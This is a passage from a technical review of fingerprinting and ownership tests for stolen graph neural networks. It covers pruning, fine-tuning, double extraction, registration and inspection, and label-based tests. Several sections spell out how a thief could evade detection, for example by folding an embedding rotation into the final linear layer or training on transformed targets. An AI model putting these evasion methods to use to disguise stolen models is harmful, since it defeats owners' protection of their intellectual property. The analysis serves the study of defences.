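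Pruning can interfere with CopyCop by making the slope at a stationary point nonzero. Suppose two hidden units contribute slopes of 2 and −2 to an embedding, so the total slope is zero. Pruning either unit leaves a nonzero slope. But if the slope is zero because ReLU has switched both units off, pruning either one leaves it at zero.

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti pruned surrogates on the Citeseer, PubMed, DBLP, Amazon and Computers datasets. CopyCop's AUC stayed stable until they had removed about 40% of the weights, then declined gradually. For GIN victims, it stayed stable up to 70%. If the surrogates lose accuracy at about the same rate as those in the GrOVe experiment, pruning isn't an attractive way to evade CopyCop.

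The figures may make the test look somewhat safer than it is. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti divide each AUC by its value before pruning, so a detector that was poor before pruning can still get a perfect score. For example, CopyCop's AUC for GIN on Amazon was only 0.64, but its score would be 1 if pruning didn't change that. They also report a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, so a dataset on which pruning defeated CopyCop might not affect the result. The 40% figures for GrOVe and CopyCop measure different things, because GrOVe's comes from verdicts at a fixed threshold and CopyCop's from AUC.

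Both experiments pruned only the copies, so neither measured the false positive rate for pruned independent models. That rate matters in practice because firms often prune models for legitimate reasons. Li and Liu warn that fingerprints are prone to "ownership collisions" after pruning or fine-tuning, in which unrelated models come to look like copies.

### Fine-tuning and double extraction

A thief can also train the surrogate further. Fine-tuning for new labels would normally change only the surrogate's classifier and leave its embeddings unchanged. Waheed and colleagues therefore tested a stronger version, in which the thief updates both the classifier and the embedding network on new data from the same distribution.

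In double extraction, the attacker copies the victim model, then runs the same attack on the copy. The second copy is therefore trained on the first copy's outputs, not the victim's. Waheed and colleagues made 18 such copies of each victim, repeated the experiment five times, and tested the copies with the classifier they had already trained. The table gives the change in average accuracy and fidelity, in percentage points, compared with ordinary Type I surrogates. Fidelity still means agreement with the original victim.

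| Dataset | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: fidelity | Extracted twice: accuracy | Extracted twice: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | +1.1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Amazon | +1.4 | +0.4 | −8.1 | −8.8 |
| CiteSeer | +3.0 | −6.9 | −7.6 | −18.8 |
| CoAuthor | +1.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| DBLP | +3.2 | −12.7 | +1.2 | −4.7 |
| PubMed | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GrOVe identified every copy in both the fine-tuning and double-extraction experiments. The strongest result is on DBLP after fine-tuning, where the copies became more accurate even though their fidelity, the share of nodes on which they agree with the victim, fell by 12.7 points. Double extraction reduced fidelity even more on CiteSeer, but it also reduced accuracy by 7.6 points. On PubMed and CoAuthor, the second extraction hardly changed either figure, so those results are weaker evidence that GrOVe can identify a copy whose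 predictions have moved further from the victim's.

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti fine-tuned surrogates on a small labelled dataset and found that CopyCop's AUC stayed stable throughout. The AUC is again a trimmed mean over five datasets, relative to its value before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the downstream task stopped improving after 20 to 40 epochs (passes through the training data), so a thief would gain little by continuing. PreGIP's watermark became harder to detect after fine-tuning, but that test used encoders stolen with their weights.

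Nandakumar and Chakrabarti don't report a test of double extraction. Their bound on a copy's ratio grows with the copy's error, and a second extraction can add to that error. If the first copy lies within 0.5 of the victim's embedding and the second within 0.5 of the first, the second can be up to 1 away from the victim's embedding. CopyCop might therefore work less well on double extraction than on fine-tuning.

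These results are weak evidence about deliberate transformations, because neither fine-tuning nor a second extraction gives the thief a reason to change the victim's coordinate system. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already reproduce that system, and a second extraction copies it from the first stolen model. GrOVe can therefore detect every twice-extracted copy and still fail when a thief rotates the embeddings.

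A thief can also combine the two methods by rotating the first copy's embeddings and training the second copy to reproduce them. The second copy's weights then produce rotated embeddings directly, so no separate rotation step is needed. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out that a thief can train a surrogate on transformed targets, but the double extraction experiment used unrotated targets.

### A failed attempt to change the distribution

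Waheed and colleagues also tried to disguise a surrogate during training by making its embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution. They trained the surrogate to imitate the victim while fooling a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish the surrogate's embeddings from Gaussian samples. This did not change the distribution of the embeddings, and GrOVe identified every one of these surrogates. Waheed and colleagues suspect that a surrogate can't match the victim closely without reproducing its distribution.

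That explanation is plausible for this design, because the two goals conflict unless the victim's own embeddings are Gaussian. But the thief can avoid the conflict by training an ordinary copy first and transforming its output afterwards. For example, replacing each value in a coordinate with the Gaussian value of the same rank gives the coordinate the desired distribution and keeps its values in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that one way of training a disguised copy failed, but it doesn't show that GrOVe can withstand a change of distribution.

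A thief also doesn't need to change the distribution of the embeddings to defeat GrOVe. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin with equal spread in every direction, any rotation leaves that distribution unchanged. But the rotation moves the embeddings of individual nodes, and GrOVe compares the two models node by node.

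## Can rules of verification, or tests that ignore embeddings, remove the problem?

A test that compares embeddings node by node can't detect a rotated copy, but a verifier who can inspect the suspect model may be able to forbid the rotation. Waheed and colleagues rely on such a ban to protect GrOVe. Other researchers ignore embeddings and test only the labels or class probabilities that a suspect model returns.

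### Registration and inspection

The procedure that Waheed and colleagues propose involves an accuser who owns the victim model, a responder who owns the suspect model, and a verifier whom both trust. Every owner must register a model before deploying it. The owner computes a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the model. The owner then obtains a secure timestamp for the commitment, for example from a blockchain or a timestamping service. In a dispute, the verifier takes five steps:

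1. Check that each model matches its commitment and timestamp.
2. Reject the claim unless the accuser registered first.
3. Check that neither model contains non-standard layers that could transform its output.
4. Draw a verification graph from the same distribution as the victim's training data.
5. Embed the graph with both models and run the ownership test, here GrOVe's classifier.

The verifier also sends the same inputs to the responder's public service and to the registered model. The two sets of embeddings should match exactly. This fidelity check exposes a responder who registers a legitimate model but sells access to a stolen one, or who registers the stolen model but transforms its embeddings before they reach customers.

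These rules have the advantage of covering every kind of post-processing. The check fails if the thief transforms the embeddings outside the registered model, whether by rotating them, cubing them or adding noise.

The rules also protect innocent firms. Suppose firm A registers a model in March, and firm B copies it in May and registers the copy in June. If B accuses A, a similarity test may well find that the models are related, but the verifier needs the timestamps to determine which came first. Because the verifier draws the verification graph, an accuser can't select nodes on which an innocent rival's model happens to resemble its own. CopyCop would need the same precaution, since an accuser who supplied the stationary points could keep only those that the rival's model shares.

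An honest service that samples neighbours at random would fail a test that requires a perfect match, unless the verifier could fix the random seed. Owners must also register every retrained version of a model. If an owner neglects to register one, a thief can register a copy first and accuse the owner of stealing it.

### A rotation inside the last layer

The inspection of layers fails against one of the simplest disguises. Suppose the last layer of the stolen copy computes h = Wz + b, where z is the output of the layer before it. Rotating the embedding by R gives

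Rh = (RW)z + Rb.

The thief can therefore replace W with RW, and b with Rb, before registering the model. The number of layers and the shapes of the matrices stay the same. The deployed model matches the registered one because both contain the rotation.

For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), let b be zero, and let z = (1, 2) for node A. The embedding is (3, 4). A 90-degree rotation turns W into the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1, 1), which looks no less standard than W but sends the same z to (−4, 3).

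Message passing doesn't stop the thief from absorbing the rotation into the last layer. Averaging neighbours' vectors combines values across nodes and the rotation combines coordinates within each vector, so the two can be applied in either order. The thief can absorb uniform scaling, translation, multiplication by any invertible matrix and up-projection in the same way, although up-projection makes the last layer wider.

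For rotations, the argument requires the thief's copy to end in a linear layer, which is a common design. If ReLU follows the matrix, the rotated vector (−4, 3) becomes (0, 3), which isn't a rotation of the original embedding. Permutations and positive scalings of individual coordinates still pass through ReLU unchanged.

A thief can also train the copy on transformed targets from the start, as Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out. For a rotation, the training is no harder than before, because

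‖ĥ′ − Rh‖ = ‖Rᵀĥ′ − h‖,

and a network with a linear last layer can produce Rᵀĥ′ as easily as ĥ′. If the copy must end in ReLU, the thief can add a constant to the targets so that every coordinate is positive.

Such a copy passes every check that Waheed and colleagues describe. GrOVe must then classify it using coordinates that no longer correspond to the victim's, the failure that inspection was meant to prevent.

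### What an inspector could still find

Inspection remains useful against disguises that need unusual code. A cube, a fifth power or sinh would be conspicuous as the last operation of a graph network. A noise generator would also stand out, as would a routine that detects near-duplicate queries and alters the answers. But sigmoid, tanh and normalisation to unit length are ordinary operations, and an inspector who rejected them would reject many legitimate models.

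The thief can hide even a cube by training a standard network on cubed targets. The longest embeddings would then dominate the training loss, and the copy would probably reproduce the others less well. Inspection would therefore make this disguise harder but not impossible.

Up-projection leaves a trace in the weights. If a thief expands 8 coordinates to 40 with a tall matrix U, the new last matrix UW has rank at most 8. An ordinary layer with 40 outputs and at least as many inputs would usually have a higher rank. The verifier can also detect up-projection without inspecting the weights, because all the 40-coordinate embeddings lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, even after a shift. Low rank doesn't prove theft, but it is a reason to reduce the dimension before comparing the models. A rotation probably leaves no comparable trace, because training starts from random weights with no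 preferred orientation.

Access to the suspect's weights could help more if the verifier used it to run a better test. With CopyCop, for example, the verifier could compute the suspect's slopes directly, without choosing a step size.

### When the responder refuses

Zhou and colleagues consider inspection unrealistic because both parties have to share their models. Waheed and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about a secret without revealing it, or trusted hardware could keep the weights confidential, but they don't specify a protocol. These techniques would address an honest firm's worry about trade secrets, but the firm would still have to participate.

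Waheed and colleagues argue that owners have reasons to register because registration protects their own models against theft, regulators may demand it, and future insurers may require it for cover. Protection against theft is little incentive for a firm that sells only stolen models.

Refusing an inspection isn't evidence of theft, since an innocent firm may also want to keep its model secret. A court or regulator could order disclosure, but the accuser would probably need some evidence first, and that would have to come from ordinary queries. Inspection may therefore settle a dispute, but it can't replace a test that uses only such queries.

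### Testing predictions

If a model returns labels, a test can use those and ignore the embeddings. If the thief's refitted classifier exactly undoes an invertible linear transformation of the embeddings, every label stays the same and the transformation doesn't affect the test. A newly trained classifier may change some labels, particularly after the embeddings are cubed or transformed in another nonlinear way. But a thief who sells predictions wants them to remain accurate, which limits how much the labels can change.

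Predictions contain much less information than embeddings, which makes ownership harder to verify from them. Zhou and colleagues showed this by giving GrOVe class probabilities instead of embeddings. Even when the suspects had familiar architectures and the thief and the verifier had queried the same nodes, GrOVe's accuracy was 100% on Cora, 61% on CiteSeer, and 50% on Amazon, DBLP and PubMed, where it missed every surrogate.

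Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the test in two ways. First, their classifier classifies a whole model at once instead of voting node by node. Its input is one list of the suspect's class probabilities for all the victim's training nodes, which on PubMed contains nearly 18,000 numbers. The verifier trains the classifier on 60 independent models and 60 practice surrogates. Second, the owner flips a fixed, randomly chosen set of features in every training node before training the victim. This "masking" changes which features the victim relies on, and surrogates inherit the change. It also makes the method partly a watermark, because the owner must plan ahead and accept some loss of accuracy, which they limit to about 5 percentage points.

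The experiments covered five datasets and five architectures in 16 settings. The hardest settings combined a new architecture, an extra layer and different query nodes. For inductive models, the test made no errors on Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP even without masking, and flagged only 0.1% of independent models on PubMed. On Amazon, masking 10% of the features reduced the false positive rate from 11.6% to 4.9%. Transductive models were harder to tell apart because the independent models are trained on the same graph as the victim. The table shows the error rates for transductive models in the hardest setting.

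| Dataset | False positives, no masking | False negatives, no masking | Features masked | False positives, masked | False negatives, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 6.5% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| CiteSeer | 0% | 0.9% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 3.7% | 18.2% | 40% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| DBLP | 29.9% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| PubMed | 33.3% | 0% | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |

These results are impressive for a test that uses only probabilities, but a false accusation rate of one in six on PubMed is far too high. Zhou and colleagues trace most of those errors to GraphSAGE victims and suggest that PubMed's 500 features are too few for light masking to work. Masking about 40% of the features removed the errors but lowered the victim's accuracy by about 10 points. PubMed also has just three classes, so the outputs of accurate models can't differ much.

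Fine-tuning and double extraction hardly affected the test, which depends more on secrecy. It missed at most 4.2% of copies when thieves had the verifier's classifier but not the verification nodes, and between 47% and 100% when they had both. The verification nodes are the victim's training nodes, so an owner who trained on a public graph may struggle to keep them secret.

### Searching for revealing graphs

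The verifier can also search for inputs on which copies and independent models behave differently. *GNNFingers* (2024) describes a method that constructs special graphs, sends them to the suspect and passes the outputs to a verification module. The method needs only query access and works for classifying nodes or graphs, matching graphs and predicting links. In tests with 200 suspect models, it made no errors on node or graph classification. This result doesn't rule out a low error rate. If 100 of the suspects were independent, for example, a method with a 3% false positive rate would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty.

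Canary, the method in *Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* (2026), uses class probabilities. The verifier trains a practice surrogate and a practice independent model, then searches for subgraphs on which their raw class scores differ most. For example, if the surrogate predicts class 1 and the independent model predicts class 2, the suspect's prediction is informative. The verifier doesn't need to know which extraction attack the thief used. On six datasets, Canary detected copies made by ten kinds of attack and withstood seven kinds of evasion.

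It reportedly has a 35.68% higher F1 score than GrOVe for the negative class, presumably the independent models. This score combines both kinds of error, so it can't be converted into a false positive rate. For example, with ten independent models and ten copies, a test that flags two independent models and misses two copies has a negative-class F1 of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 20%. A test that misses five copies but flags no independent models has the same F1 with a false positive rate of zero, which is much better for the owners of independent models.

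*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) uses existing nodes near the victim's decision boundary, where its top two classes have similar scores. A label test measures how often the suspect and the victim agree on these nodes. An embedding test measures the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings, which is roughly how far one set must move to become the other. On CiteSeer, the label test scored 59.3 on a measure that rewards both recognising copies and clearing independent models, compared with 15.3 to 20.5 for three watermarks.

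A test that compares embeddings and a test that compares labels can give different results for the same victim and copy. Rotating the embeddings of A and B by 90 degrees moves them about 7 units in Wasserstein distance, but a classifier adjusted for the rotation returns the same labels.

Nodes near the boundary have a drawback, because small copying errors can change their labels too. Shen, Seraj and colleagues prove that a copy agrees with the victim on a node with probability at least

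1 − (C − 1) exp(−γ²/8σ²),

where C is the number of classes, γ is the gap between the victim's top two scores and σ measures the scale of the copying error. With three classes, the guarantee reaches 90% only if γ is about five times σ. For nodes very close to the boundary, it guarantees nothing. The most revealing nodes for exposing independent models are thus the ones where the theory offers least assurance that a copy will agree.

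### What prediction tests give up

A thief can also disguise a model's predictions. If a model's scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2% but leaves the label the same. Zhou and colleagues don't test this change, which could mislead a classifier trained on ordinary probabilities. Zhao and colleagues study services that round their scores or return only the top label to deter theft. A thief could use the same measures to withhold information from a verifier.

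The tests also need both models to perform the same task. If the victim sorts papers into three subjects and the copy predicts fraud, the verifier can't compare their labels directly. PreGIP's label test works across different tasks, but it still needs labels, which a service that returns only embeddings doesn't provide. A thief has the most reason to transform embeddings when running such a service.

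### Supplying the missing classifier

A verifier could create the missing task by training a classifier on the suspect's embeddings. Let H contain the embeddings of n nodes, one per row, and let y contain the target value that the verifier assigns to each node. If H has full column rank, a least-squares classifier gives a new node with embedding h the score

hᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy.

If the thief replaces every embedding h with Mh, where M is invertible, the embedding matrix H becomes HMᵀ and M cancels out of the formula. If the classifier has an intercept, shifts cancel too. The verifier can fit one classifier to the victim's embeddings and another to the suspect's, then compare their scores on nodes that neither classifier has seen.

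In the running example, the verifier labels A as −1 and B as 1, then predicts the label of C. The victim places the nodes at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 8), and its classifier gives C a score of −2. The copy, whose embeddings are rotated by 90 degrees, gives the same score. The independent model, with nodes at (2, 5), (5, 1) and (7, 7), gives −0.3. All three scores are negative, so the predicted labels are the same, and only the scores distinguish the copy from the independent model.

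Real labels would often make independent models look alike. On PubMed, the victim and independent models in the GrOVe experiments were both about 85% accurate on average. Two models with that accuracy give the same correct label to at least 69% of nodes, whether or not one copied the other. Invented targets should better distinguish copies from independent models, because neither model learned to predict them. The verifier could assign these targets at random, so the two models would not need to share a task.

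But with invented targets, the test again depends on the embeddings' geometry. If the verifier uses the victim's own coordinates as targets, the method becomes the linear regression that could align two models, so it also needs more nodes than coordinates and can mistake an innocent rival for a copy. It would also have trouble with a copy whose coordinates were cubed, because a linear classifier can't undo the cube. A small neural network might, but two such networks can differ on new nodes only because they started from different random weights. None of the works on prediction tests discussed here tries this approach on a service that returns only embeddings.
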